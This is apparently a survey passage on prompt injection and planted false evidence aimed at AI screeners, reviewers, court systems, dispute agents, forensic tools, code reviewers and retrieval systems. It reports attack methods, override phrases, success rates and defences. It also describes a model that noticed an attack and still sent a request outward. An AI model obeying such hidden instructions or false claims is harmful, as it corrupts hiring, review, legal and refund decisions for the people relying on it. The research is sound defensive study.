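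Data injection, which adds hidden text but no explicit instruction, made up 90.5% of the flagged résumés in the first dataset and 95.7% in the second. Hidden lists of skills were the most common kind, and some applicants copied the requirements from the job advertisement word for word. By these percentages, only about 140 résumés contained an instruction to the model, or roughly one in 1,400. About 60% of those combined several techniques, such as an order to disregard earlier instructions followed by a favourable verdict. Another 28% or so only made a demand, such as to hire the applicant. A few claimed that the candidate had already been approved.

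The 1% figure could be too high or too low. A manual check suggested that about 14% of the detector's flags were false alarms, which would lower the rate to about 0.9%. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless call their figure a lower bound, because the detector may miss some hidden text. They inspected 100 résumés that neither this detector nor a second one had flagged, and found no injections. But if 3% of the unflagged résumés contained hidden text, a sample of 100 would still include none about one time in twenty. The true rate could therefore be several times higher than 1%.

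The data in the study show prevalence rising and then falling, although the abstract says it has risen noticeably over the past one to two years. In the longer dataset, the rate stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to late 2023, jumped to about 1.2% in 2024 and dropped to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the shorter dataset, it fell from around 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025. The estimated number of injected résumés in the matching product still kept growing, because the total number of résumés grew faster than the rate fell. Zhang and colleagues suggest that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and fear of being caught caused the fall, but they tested neither explanation.

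The label "prompt injection" also fits the early cases poorly. Applicants who hid lists of skills in 2019 were trying to influence keyword searches, since few employers, if any, were screening with LLMs. Someone who hid a similar list in 2025 may have had the same kind of filter in mind. The count therefore measures concealed text in résumés, and only the small group with explicit instructions was clearly aimed at a language model. That group made up 9.5% of the flagged résumés in the more recent dataset and 4.3% in the longer one. Zhang and colleagues see this difference as a sign of possible growth, but the two datasets also come from different sources.

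Applicants in more than one profession hid instructions in their résumés. Technology workers accounted for the most cases, mainly because they submitted the most résumés, and their rate was close to average. In both datasets, applicants with a master's degree had slightly higher rates than those with a bachelor's.

The study did not measure hiring outcomes. The résumés came without records of the resulting decisions, and Zhang and colleagues chose not to test attacks on live screening systems. Applicants in the 1% may have gained an interview, lost a chance at one or seen no effect.

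### When hidden text would help an applicant

In their ranking experiments, Baxi and colleagues tested the sentence of praise described earlier and a command to rate the candidate above all others regardless of the résumés' contents. All ten candidates had five years of experience in some trials, while in others five had five years and five had ten. The table gives the average number of places a candidate gained when only that candidate added the text.

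| Model | Candidate who added the text | Praise | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Equal to the others | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Less experienced | 3.0 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | More experienced | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | Equal to the others | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | Less experienced | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | More experienced | 0.1 | 1.0 |

Praise had little effect on GPT-4o mini's rankings, but the command changed them. The more experienced candidates gained less, partly because they started nearer the top. Baxi and colleagues write that less experienced candidates can occasionally overtake more experienced ones, which understates the command's effect on DeepSeek-V3.2. The average rank of five candidates out of ten can't be worse than eighth, so an average gain of 6.5 places put the candidate who added the command first or second on average.

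The advantage from hidden instructions shrinks as more candidates use them. On DeepSeek-V3.2, with equally experienced candidates, it fell steadily and almost vanished once about 80% of the résumés contained them. If 1% of applicants hide text, as in the hireEZ data, an applicant who does so in a pool of ten has about a 9% chance of facing a rival who did the same. Attempts are therefore rare enough today for each to have close to its full effect, provided the employer's system behaves like the models in the experiment.

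Baxi and colleagues' results may not carry over to real hiring systems. They put the instructions directly into the model's input, so no parser could discard them. They used synthetic résumés with a common template, one job description and two models, one of them GPT-4o mini from 2024. Most real applicants who hide text use lists of keywords, which the experiment did not test. The results show how strongly an instruction can affect a ranking once it reaches the model, but not how often instructions reach the model in a real hiring system.

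### Papers that address their reviewers

In mid-2025 Nikkei Asia reported that researchers were hiding instructions to AI reviewers in preprints, papers posted online before peer review. Superinteressante's *Cientistas ocultam comandos de IA em artigos para obter boas avaliações* summarises the findings. Nikkei traced the preprints, most of them in computer science, to 14 institutions in eight countries, and *Nature* found hidden messages in at least 18 studies. The practice seems to have begun in November 2024, when a researcher at Nvidia suggested it on social media as a way to avoid harsh AI reviews. Many of the messages were a sentence or two long, but one paper had 186 words of tiny white text in the space after a full stop, including directions to describe any weakness as minor and easily fixed.

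These instructions can work only if a reviewer gives the paper to an LLM, which many venues prohibit. Keuper notes that some commentators therefore regarded them as self-defence. According to Li and colleagues, ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, classified them as research misconduct in its 2026 policy. Some hidden prompts come from conference organisers, who have added them to papers to catch reviewers who use AI, as The Scientist reported in *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* (2026).

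In November 2026, Taylor & Francis retracted an article from *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering* after readers found hidden instructions to an AI reviewer in its data availability statement. The authors admitted adding the prompt to the revised manuscript, according to the retraction notice quoted in Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by journal after investigation*. It remained in the text through every later stage up to publication. Nobody has shown that it affected a review.

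Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes a second case, which Nick Brown, a researcher who looks for problems in published work, found by searching for typical injection phrases. A preprint had a tiny instruction hidden in a figure, in exactly the colour of the graph behind it. The instruction was to write a balanced review that still came out favourable, which would look less suspicious than unbroken praise. The journal version of the paper doesn't contain the text, so it is unclear whether any reviewer's software read it.

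### Why tests of score inflation disagree

Controlled tests have found effects ranging from none to complete control of the rating. Keuper had ten models review 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR in 2024, first without an injection and then with a short sentence praising or condemning the paper and asking for matching scores. GPT-5-mini recommended 54% of the papers without the injection, 100% with the praise and 0% with the condemnation. *Are Large Language Models Better Peer-Reviewers Than Humans?* reports much smaller changes. Bonifazi, Buratti and colleagues hid a request for strong acceptance on every page of 400 papers. On their ICLR papers, GPT-4o mini's average score rose from 5.54 to 5.86 out of 10 and Gemini 1.5 Flash's from 4.37 to 4.82, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's stayed almost the same.

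Some of the disagreement arises because the models rated papers highly even without injected instructions. When *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested an instruction found in real preprints, the model had already given the paper a very high rating without it, so the test could not show an improvement. Keuper had the same problem on a larger scale. Without any injection, Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended 94% of the papers and Mistral Medium 99%, whereas human reviewers gave positive ratings 43% of the time. The hostile sentence took both models from accepting nearly every paper to accepting none, which shows an influence that the high starting rates conceal.

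The tests also measure different outcomes. ICLR's rating scale consists of 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10. Keuper counts a 6, "borderline accept", as a positive rating. Among papers that a model first rated below 8, Li and colleagues count those that reach 8 or more after the attack. A rise from 6 to 8 is therefore a success only by Li and colleagues' measure, and a rise from 5 to 6 only by Keuper's. Bonifazi and colleagues report averages over all papers, which can hide large changes to a few of them.

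Models differ greatly in how easily hidden instructions sway them, even within a single test. Li and colleagues put the same hidden instruction into 898 papers and tested 12 models. The instruction raised the score to 8 or higher for 71% of the papers that Gemini 3 Flash had rated below 8, compared with 67% for GPT-4o mini and under 2% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI's models became much harder to manipulate between 2024 and 2026, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, from May 2026, was about as easy to manipulate as Gemini 2.5 Flash, released eleven months earlier.

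A difference between models can't explain why results for the same model vary so much from one test to another.

| Model | One test | Li and colleagues: share of papers rated below 8 that reached 8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Keuper: positive ratings rose from 54% to 100% | 7% to 8%, depending on the conference |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Keuper: positive ratings rose from 85% to 100% | 65% to 71% |
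| GPT-4o mini | Bonifazi and colleagues: average score on ICLR papers rose from 5.54 to 5.86 | 26% to 94% |

The different ways of counting explain only part of the gap for GPT-5-mini, because Li and colleagues found that it raised its score at all for only 10% to 20% of the papers. The wording and position of the injected text probably matter more. Keuper's sentence came at the start of the user's message, before the paper, and read like a reviewer's own comment. Li and colleagues used a command to ignore previous instructions, a familiar attack phrase that developers may have trained newer models to resist. A model that resists this phrase may still be influenced by a polite remark in the right place.

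For GPT-4o mini, the reviewing prompt is a more likely explanation. Bonifazi and colleagues told the model to act as a rigorous reviewer, keep to the conference's acceptance rate and reject weak papers outright. The model never scored a paper above 7 without the injection, and gave an 8 only five times with it. Under the prompt used by Li and colleagues, the same model gave 40% of the papers from ICLR 2025 at least an 8 before any attack. But the prompt can't be the whole explanation, because with the same prompt and hidden instruction, the attack raised 92% of the lower-rated papers from ICLR 2023 to 8 or more but only 26% of those from ICLR 2025. Li and colleagues do not explain this difference.

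Li and colleagues also varied the attack, using Gemini 3 Flash on papers from ICLR 2023. A request for full marks raised the score of every paper that had started below 8, while a request to leave out negative points raised only 37% of them. With the wording held constant, an instruction raised 91% of the scores when placed at the end of the paper, 73% at the top and 58% in the middle. Nine copies of the instruction did slightly worse than one. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) likewise found that extra copies added little, and suggests that a model either accepts an injected instruction or rejects it.

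Some of the smaller effects may be due to chance. Li and colleagues report no second review of the unaltered papers, so they can't separate the effect of the instruction from ordinary variation between reviews. They also chose papers because their first score was low, and some of these would score higher the second time anyway. GPT-5.4 raised its score for 9.5% of the papers, and some of those increases could be due to this variation. Llama 3.3 70B raised its score for every eligible paper from two of the conferences, but it had rated so few papers below 8 that only about 20 were eligible from one and 10 from the other.

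A hidden instruction can change the rating without changing the substance of the review. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* found that reviews with the hidden instruction gave modestly higher scores but raised almost the same topics, in almost the same proportions, as reviews without it. An editor who compared the criticisms with the rating might notice a mismatch, but sorting papers by score would not reveal it.

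Reviewers can weaken the attack by asking for criticism. In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, the injections made no difference when the reviewer requested a negative review. Bonifazi and colleagues found the same for both Gemini models when the reviewer's prompt demanded rejection, but the injections still raised GPT-4o mini's average score on ICLR papers from 4.03 to 4.54. Demanding rejection is not a solution for a real conference, because it biases the review against honest authors.

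Splitting the judgement into smaller questions looks more practical. *RubricReviewer* (2026) describes a system that judges a paper separately on many specific criteria, tying each verdict to the paper's content, before it gives a rating. A hidden instruction to recommend acceptance moved its average rating by 0.02 points, compared with 0.10 to 1.03 for the other systems in the test. These figures come from the system's developers, who used one fixed instruction. A determined author could write a more effective one. In *Give a Positive Review Only*, researchers refined the injected text against a simulated reviewer and often obtained full marks from leading models. Nobody has yet reported such an attack on the rubric system.

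An author who hides an instruction also risks having the model mark the paper down for it. In Bonifazi and colleagues' test, GPT-4o mini gave one of the altered papers a score of 1 and cited the hidden prompt as a reason.

### Court filings in Brazil

Lawyers in Brazil have hidden instructions in documents filed with several courts, and judges have punished them whether or not the attempt worked. The first widely reported cases date from May 2026. Sampi's *Fraude com IA em ações judiciais faz Justiça punir advogado em SP* (2026) covers a labour court in Parauapebas, Pará, and the state court of São Paulo. Estado de Minas' *Prompt injection em petições deflagra multas a advogados* (2026) adds later cases, including some from the Superior Court of Justice (STJ), the highest court for most non-constitutional matters, and the Supreme Federal Court (STF). The second article promotes a software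 firm's detector, but other news reports confirm its account of the two STF cases.

| Court | What the hidden text asked for | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Labour court, Parauapebas | A superficial defence that left the claimant's documents unchallenged | Joint fine of 10% of the value of the claim for two lawyers; 30-day provisional suspension by the state bar |
| State court, São Paulo | Free legal aid, urgent relief and a summons for the defendant | Requests rejected; fine of ten minimum wages; referral to prosecutors and the bar |
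| Labour court, São Paulo | A draft judgment dismissing the claim | Fine of ten minimum wages for two lawyers |
| STJ, Sixth Panel | A reading of a criminal appeal that favoured the defence | Referral to the bar and federal prosecutors |
| STJ, Second Panel | Not reported | Fine of 10% of the value of the claim for the municipality that filed the appeal |
| STF, first case | A ruling in favour of the appeal | Fine of two minimum wages; referral to the bar and federal prosecutors |
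| STF, second case | Refusal of all "GPT commands" | Fine of R$5,000; referral to the bar and federal prosecutors |

The Parauapebas instruction may have targeted either the court's AI software or the opponent's. Sampi reports the judge's view that the lawyers wanted an AI system to produce results favourable to their client, which fits either target, and Estado de Minas mentions both. The wording suggests the opponent's software, because contesting a claim and challenging its documents are tasks for the defendant's lawyer. The target makes no difference under the authority test, because a claimant has no right to decide how the court rules or how the other side responds.

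A court cannot fully protect a case by checking the files that enter its own systems, because the defendant's lawyers receive the same documents and may give them to whatever AI tool they use. If that tool obeyed a hidden instruction and the lawyers did not notice, the judge would receive a weak defence with nothing hidden in it.

In the first STF case, the lawyer may have been trying to influence an AI system that didn't exist. Veja's *Supremo descobre primeira tentativa de fraude com IA* reports that the court's technology department found the white text in a filing assigned to Justice Cristiano Zanin, whose office said it doesn't use AI to analyse cases or justify decisions. Zanin fined the lawyer for breaching the duty of loyalty between the parties and sent the matter to the court's First Panel. Macia's *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado* (2026) reports that by 25 September 2026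 Zanin and Justice Alexandre de Moraes had voted for the fine, and the lawyer had admitted the tactic and blamed it on "anguish".

Moraes imposed the fine in the second case, which Pontes reported on 1 October in *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema* (2026). The hidden text, in the header of a defence filing, was only an instruction to deny all GPT commands. Bernardes (2026), in *Moraes multa advogado por comando oculto para influenciar IA do STF*, reports that the court's technical staff classified it as a possible attempt to bypass security mechanisms or override a model's instructions. Taken literally, the instruction was not aimed at a particular ruling, unlike the other known examples. A model that obeyed it might refuse to process the document, which in NIST's terms would be an attack on availability. Moraes still treated it as an affront to the dignity of the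 justice system.

The São Paulo state court said that its judges discovered the hidden text while using AI tools under supervision. National rules there prohibit automated judicial decisions and require human review, so a judge would still have had to review the output even if an injection had succeeded. None of the reports describes a ruling that hidden text changed, but they cover only attempts that someone caught, and a successful one would be less likely to be discovered.

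The lawyer in the second STF case claimed not to know what the document contained, but Moraes rejected this defence. A lawyer can unknowingly copy invisible text by reusing a downloaded template or a colleague's draft. Estado de Minas warns of this risk and notes that Brazil's higher courts have not accepted ignorance as an excuse.

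## False evidence that contains no instruction

A false claim can change a decision without telling the model to do anything. In the refund dispute described earlier, the order record authorises $899.99 and the buyer claims $1,074.99 in his evidence. He could write a command to pay the higher amount, as some applicants and lawyers did in their hidden text. He could instead give a reason for the extra $175, such as a repair cost that the platform supposedly adds to refunds. Because the system is meant to read evidence and settle on an amount, such a reason looks like ordinary evidence.

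Zhang and colleagues at Amazon call this task tampering, because the attacker changes the outcome of the system's existing task instead of giving it a new task. The system still resolves the dispute and uses the refund function, but enters the wrong number.

### Six beliefs an attacker can target

Zhang and colleagues sort attacks by which of six beliefs each one targets. They take their list from the partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of an agent that acts on incomplete information. A "belief" here is a role that information plays in a decision, and they do not claim that a language model stores the six separately.

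| Belief | Question it answers | The buyer's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | What result should the system aim for? | It should refund $1,074.99 |
| Decision rule | What rule sets the amount? | Policy adds the $175 repair cost |
| Consequences | What will happen after a refund? | A smaller refund will make the buyer reverse the payment through the bank |
| Available actions | Which amounts can the system pay? | It can't process less than $1,074.99 |
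| Meaning of an observation | What does the $899.99 in the record mean? | It leaves out a repair allowance |
| Current state | What is true now? | The authorised total is $1,074.99 |

Most earlier benchmarks test only the first kind of attack, a direct command. The other five give the system a reason to choose the higher figure on its own. Grammar doesn't reliably distinguish the two, since the buyer can phrase a claim about the record as an order to read $899.99 as the price before repairs. Checking the record may not expose a false claim about what it means, because the system can find exactly the figure the buyer mentioned and still pay too much.

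### How the benchmark worked

The 90 cases come from three simulated workplaces. In 28 cases, a company's internal assistant reads documents and messages from vendors, partners and clients. In 31, a maintenance bot for an open-source software project reads text from outside contributors. The other 31 are marketplace disputes in which either the buyer or the seller may be the attacker. The harmful outcomes include wrong refunds, excessive access rights and false statements in emails.

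Each case keeps the task, the attacker, the place where the text appears and the harmful outcome the same, and varies only the attacker's text. Zhang and colleagues kept up to three separately written attacks per belief, plus one that combines several beliefs, which gave 1,343 single-belief attacks and 90 combined ones. They ran every attack on five models (GLM-5, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5), first without a defence and then with each of seven defences. They also ran every case without an attack.

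Software scored both the task and the attack by checking amounts, recipients and other fixed values in the log of the system's actions. For free text, such as an email body, Claude Sonnet 4 answered a yes/no question about the text three times, and the majority answer set the score. Human annotators agreed with 173 of the 178 scores they checked.

### Results without a defence

The attacks succeeded in 17.0% of undefended runs on average, ranging from 11.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% for DeepSeek V3.1. They succeeded most often against the software project (23.4%), followed by the company assistant (14.8%) and the marketplace (12.7%).

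Some beliefs don't fit every case, so the averages for different beliefs cover slightly different sets of cases. The table therefore also gives the results for the 37 cases that have attacks on all six beliefs. Its last column shows the results when a detector removed suspicious text first.

| Belief | No defence, all cases | No defence, 37 matched cases | Detection and removal, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
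| Objective | 15.0% | 9.4% | 2.4% |
| Decision rule | 21.2% | 15.0% | 5.4% |
| Consequences | 13.7% | 11.3% | 2.7% |
| Available actions | 19.0% | 17.6% | 3.9% |
| Meaning of an observation | 12.4% | 12.5% | 9.5% |
| Current state | 18.6% | 21.8% | 12.1% |
| Several combined | 21.8% | 21.1% | 14.0% |

Without defences, only false claims about the decision rule clearly worked better than commands, by 6.2 percentage points (95% interval 2.0 to 10.4). The intervals for the other four beliefs include zero, so the results don't establish that false claims generally work better. In the 37 matched cases, false claims about the current state succeeded more than twice as often as commands, but the sample is small.

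The outcome the attacker wants may matter more. When the attacker wanted the system to write something, commands succeeded in 22.9% of runs and claims about the current state in 12.7%. When the attacker wanted a different value or choice, such as an amount, a recipient or a permission, commands succeeded in 9.4% and state claims in 23.3%. Decision support mostly produces values and choices, so false state claims may endanger it more than commands do. This conclusion is tentative because the difference between the two kinds of outcome is statistically clear for commands but not for state claims.

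A tester who tries only commands will miss some weaknesses. With three attempts per case, commands succeeded at least once in 24.8% of cases, while attempts drawn from the other beliefs did so in 33.3%.

The camera dispute mentioned earlier shows how much the choice of false claim can matter. The buyer measured 8.2 frames per second, the seller advertised 20, and under the platform's policy, measurements that contradict a listing count as objective evidence. Neither a command to deny the refund nor a long argument that the buyer's tests were subjective worked on any of the five models. An invented report from the manufacturer's service centre that the camera met its specifications worked on three.

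Those three models had enough information to reject the report. It described an inspection that followed the buyer's complaint and ended on 22 January, but the buyer didn't open the dispute until 24 January. The listing also gave a shutter count of 12,450, while both parties' evidence showed 47,832, so the camera didn't match its description regardless of its speed. Across all 12 single-belief attacks on this dispute, 8 of 60 runs ended with the refund denied.

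### What the seven defences did

A defence can stop attacks by blocking legitimate tasks as well, so the table shows task completion alongside attack success. All figures are averages over the five models.

| Defence | How it works | Attack success | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 17.0% | 95.3% | 83.7% |
| Spotlighting | Puts markers around text from outside sources | 15.6% | 98.7% | 85.8% |
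| Sandwich | Repeats the user's request after each piece of retrieved text | 10.4% | 98.5% | 89.4% |
| DRIFT, removal only | Uses an LLM to find and remove suspected injections | 6.6% | 98.0% | 93.3% |
| DRIFT, full | Also checks actions against a plan and a list of expected values | 7.0% | 88.9% | 83.4% |
| Progent | Allows only actions that fit a policy written by an LLM | 15.4% | 74.9% | 65.0% |
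| CaMeL | Requires important values to come from trusted fields | 1.3% | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| ARGUS | Allows changes only if the request or apparently normal evidence supports them | 9.8% | 78.9% | 69.8% |

CaMeL's 1.3% attack success rate is much less impressive given that it finished only about one task in eight, which left it few chances to do the wrong thing. Removal-only DRIFT offered the best balance, with the lowest attack success rate of any defence that still completed at least 90% of tasks when nobody was attacking.

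That average combines very different results for different types of attack. DRIFT's removal step cut the success rate of commands from 15.0% to 2.4%, but only reduced that of attacks on the meaning of an observation from 12.4% to 9.5% and attacks on the current state from 18.6% to 12.1%. In logs from two of the models, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the detector completely removed between 78% and 85% of the commands, but only 26% to 34% of the false observations and facts. The detector looks for attempts to redirect the system, so it often fails to remove all of a false statement, such as one about what a figure includes.

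This gap remained when Zhang and colleagues reworded the attacks to evade a separate detector that received only the submitted item. Its detection rate fell from 98.9% to 74.3% for commands and from 66.3% to 31.9% for claims about the current state. But the reworded state claims were no more successful against DRIFT itself, which suggests that text written to evade one detector doesn't automatically work better against another.

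Checking the system's actions helped very little. Under the full version of DRIFT and Progent, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted 173 harmful actions in the logged runs, and the defences blocked 11. The task requires paying a refund, so a policy that permits refunds will let a wrong one through unless it also checks for the right amount.

Telling the model which sources to trust seems to take fewer resources and looks more promising. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues added instructions naming the authoritative sources in each workplace, such as platform policy over either party's claims. Attack success fell to 8.9%, and the models completed 99.3% of tasks when nobody attacked. A more general ranking of sources reduced attack success only to 12.8%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that both results may be too favourable, because the instructions state the principle the researchers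 used to build the cases.

A model may also resist a false fact without warning the user. When GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 explicitly rejected an attack, they nearly always pointed to the source the user had designated. Sonnet 4.5 also called the text manipulative 69% of the time when it rejected a command, but much less often when it rejected a false fact or observation. An organisation that relies on these warnings would therefore hear about clumsy commands more often than plausible false evidence.

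### How far the results carry over

The benchmark uses invented people, records and workplaces. Its newest Claude model dates from September 2025, so current models may resist more of these attacks. Each attack ran only once per model and defence. The defences are adaptations of published systems, and the originals may perform differently.

Other features of the design affect how often an attack would succeed in practice. Every request names the source that settles the disputed question, which real requests seldom do, so a real system may have less guidance for rejecting a false claim. The attackers also never saw the system's replies, so they couldn't revise their text in response. On the other hand, Zhang and colleagues paired every attack with a task that reaches the targeted decision. A real buyer or vendor can't arrange that, so some of their false claims would never come up. The 17.0%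 is best read as the success rate when the system faces the targeted decision.

### Planted evidence in criminal investigations

Investigators who examine a seized computer face this problem in an extreme form, because the suspect controlled what is on it. Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, distinguish five things a suspect can do to the evidence:

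- destroy it before anyone examines it
- hide it from whoever is looking
- obstruct the examination, for example by supplying more material than a model can process
- modify or invent content so that it supports a false conclusion
- inject content that makes the software or model act for the suspect

The categories depend on whether a conventional forensic program, a human examiner or an AI model reads the evidence. An examiner can treat a statement that a file is irrelevant as a claim to check, but a model may treat it as an order to skip the file. Breitinger and colleagues conclude that a defender can't tell from the text alone which will happen, or which countermeasure will apply. The authority test avoids this difficulty because a suspect has no right to decide which files matter, however the model interprets the sentence.

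Their full taxonomy also records the suspect's objective, where the material sits and how the suspect conceals it. Placement and concealment together can create a "perception gap", in which one reader notices something that another cannot. Examples include white text in a PDF and a photo whose stored location contradicts the scene it shows, which only a reader that compares the two will notice.

Breitinger and colleagues demonstrated three attacks on gemma-4-12b, a small open model that they connected to the forensic program Autopsy. In the first, a disk held two photographs of rhinoceroses and a note made to look like image classifier output that identified the animals as triceratops. When the examiner asked for pictures classified as rhinos, the model reported that there were none. Its response mentioned the note, so a careful examiner could have opened the photographs and seen the mistake.

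The model couldn't do that, because the software passed it every file as text. When Breitinger and colleagues gave it a tool for viewing images, it reported that the note contradicted the photographs. They also gave a second model such a tool, but the attack still succeeded.

The note also told the model to disregard the earlier rhinoceros label, so the experiment can't show that a false claim alone would have been enough. The other two attacks relied on instructions. One led the model to save a false warning about disk corruption on the examiner's computer. The other led it to contact an outside web address, which could alert the suspect. In that run, the model's reasoning mentioned a possible attack, but the model still made the request. Restricting what the model may write or contact would block both actions, but it would not protect the conclusion about the photographs.

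Each demonstration is a single run, so the paper shows that such attacks are possible but does not measure how often they work. In wider testing, the attacks worked less often on larger models, and some models never opened the planted note.

### False audit claims in code review

A larger experiment on software found that planted claims had almost no effect. For *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) wrote 100 short programs, each with one security flaw, and asked eight models to find the flaws. Thornton added comments (notes for readers that don't affect how the code runs) falsely stating that a security team had audited and approved the code, and compared the results with those for the same code without comments.

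| Model | Flaws found, no comments | With false audit comments | Newly missed | Newly found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% | 1 | 5 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% | 5 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% | 10 | 12 |
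| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% | 12 | 17 |

None of the changes was statistically significant. More elaborate comments, with named reviewers or references to real security standards, did no better on the 30 programs where Thornton tried them. Individual verdicts changed even when the average did not, as the last two columns show. Llama reversed its verdict on 23 programs, but almost equally in both directions, so an attacker who wanted a particular flaw to pass would have gained little on average. Thornton ran each combination once, so it is impossible to tell how many of these reversals were random.

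The scoring may have hidden some successful attacks. A reply counted as finding the flaw if it contained one of a list of keywords, so a model that repeated a comment's words (such as "no SQL injection risk") could get credit for finding a flaw it had dismissed. This error can occur only when there is a comment to repeat, which weakens Thornton's argument that any scoring bias cancels out because the same keywords apply to both versions. A check of 14 replies to the more elaborate comments found one such case.

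The audit comments also told the reviewer not to report the flaw, so they weren't purely false claims either. Another set came closer because it misdescribed the code without mentioning an audit. All five commercial models found fewer flaws with these comments than without any, by about one to four percentage points. Drops that small could be due to chance, although they occurred in all five models.

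### Why some false claims work and others don't

Thornton thinks code reviewers resist false comments because they can check the comments against the code, whereas reviewing a scientific paper involves more subjective judgement. The rhinoceros experiment fits this explanation, since the first model rejected the note once it had access to the photographs. The Amazon benchmark fits less well, because about one attack in six succeeded even though the system could in every case consult a record or procedure that settled the question.

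Other experiments on code review found large effects, even though the models could read the code. In *Measuring and Exploiting Confirmation Bias in LLM-Assisted Security Code Review*, Mitropoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) told four older models in the review request that the code was free of bugs, and detection fell by 16 to 93 percentage points. The person asking for the review made that claim, so it isn't an attack by the code's author. In a second experiment, they put false claims in the descriptions that accompany code changes. GitHub Copilot approved 6 of 34 harmful changes and gave unclear advice on another 6. Against Claude Code, attacks succeeded in 88% of 17 cases when the attacker could revise the description after each review. Telling both systems to ignore the descriptions, and also removing them for Claude Code, restored nearly all the missed detections. *ALIBI* (2026)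 also reports that detectors are highly vulnerable to comments adapted to the code and the detector.

Two differences probably explain most of the disagreement. Thornton wrote the comments once, without seeing any replies, while the most successful attacks used feedback. The flaws also differed. Thornton's programs were typically 15 to 60 lines long, and most of their flaws were easy for the commercial models to spot. The Copilot test used 34 changes that all four models had already missed after being told the code was safe, and many of these changes removed a subtle check. A bare claim that someone has audited the code gives a model little reason to overlook a familiar flaw. A specific explanation of why a check is unnecessary is harder to refute, because the model may have to trace the rest of the program to see that the explanation is wrong. The invented service report in the camera dispute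 would be hard to refute for a similar reason, since the model could do so only by comparing the report's date with another record. No experiment has yet varied how hard the false claim is to verify while keeping everything else the same.

If difficulty is the main factor, giving the model an independent check should help more than deleting the claims. Thornton's results suggest that it does. Adding a conventional code scanner's findings to the request recovered 27 of 57 missed flaws, while removing all comments recovered 17. Removing the comments also lowered DeepSeek Chat's detection rate from 93% to 89%. However, the comparison favours the scanner because Thornton had used scanners to confirm that every flaw in the set was detectable. In practice, a scanner would not help with flaws it misses.

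## Placing false material in the sources a system consults

Checking a claim against another source protects a system only if the attacker hasn't written that source too. Many AI systems search a document store or the web before they answer, and outsiders can often add to both. The buyer in the refund dispute could submit evidence only in his own case, but a false page about the platform's refund policy could affect every case in which the system uses it.

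### How a system finds its evidence

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the practice of searching for relevant documents and giving them to a language model along with the question. Suppose an office manager asks an assistant which antivirus program to buy. A typical system works in four steps:

1. Before anyone asks a question, software splits every document into passages and converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning.
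2. The software converts the manager's question into an embedding as well, and picks the passages whose embeddings are most similar to it.
3. In many systems a second model, the reranker, compares each of these passages with the question more closely and reorders them.
4. The language model receives the question and the top few passages, and writes its answer from them.

If the model receives only the five highest-ranked passages, the sixth has no effect, and a planted passage that reaches the top five displaces a genuine one. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) measures this displacement separately, because a planted passage can keep real evidence from the model even if the model never follows an instruction in it.

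### Retrieved, then accepted

To work, a planted passage must meet two conditions, which *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) calls the retrieval condition and the generation condition. The search must rank the passage among the top few results, and the model must give the attacker's answer after reading it. These conditions can conflict. A copy of the question is easy to retrieve but contains no answer, while a persuasive false story may not resemble the question closely enough to be retrieved.

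Zou and colleagues therefore built each passage from two parts. An LLM wrote a short false account that supported the chosen answer, and they put the question in front of it so that the search would retrieve the passage. The attacker had to be able to add text to the database but needed no other access to it, and none to the search software or the answering model. The table shows the results of planting five texts for each of 100 factual questions in a database of about 2.7 million passages. The system retrieved five passages per question and answered with PaLM 2, a Google model of the time.

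| Planted text | Share of retrieved passages that were planted | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| Random characters optimised for retrieval | 99% | 1% |
| Text optimised to control the model's output | 0% | 2% |
| A command to give the false answer | 73% | 62% |
| The false account alone | 48% | 69% |
| The question and the false account | 96% | 97% |

The first three attacks failed because each met at most one condition. The full attack also worked on two other databases and seven other models, with success rates between 88% and 99%.

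These rates are high partly because the attacker supplied nearly all the evidence. With 96% of the retrieved passages planted, the model saw on average fewer than one honest passage for every four questions. The experiment shows that a model will usually repeat a false answer when its sources agree on it, but it does not show that one false source can override four honest ones. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) addresses that harder case by allowing the attacker only one planted text per question, and it reports better results than earlier attacks.

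### What has changed since 2024

Splitting and reranking make retrieval poisoning harder. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, measured how much of a planted document's similarity to the question survives when software cuts the document into pieces:

$$\text{signal retention}=\frac{\text{similarity of the best piece to the question}}{\text{similarity of the whole document to the question}}$$

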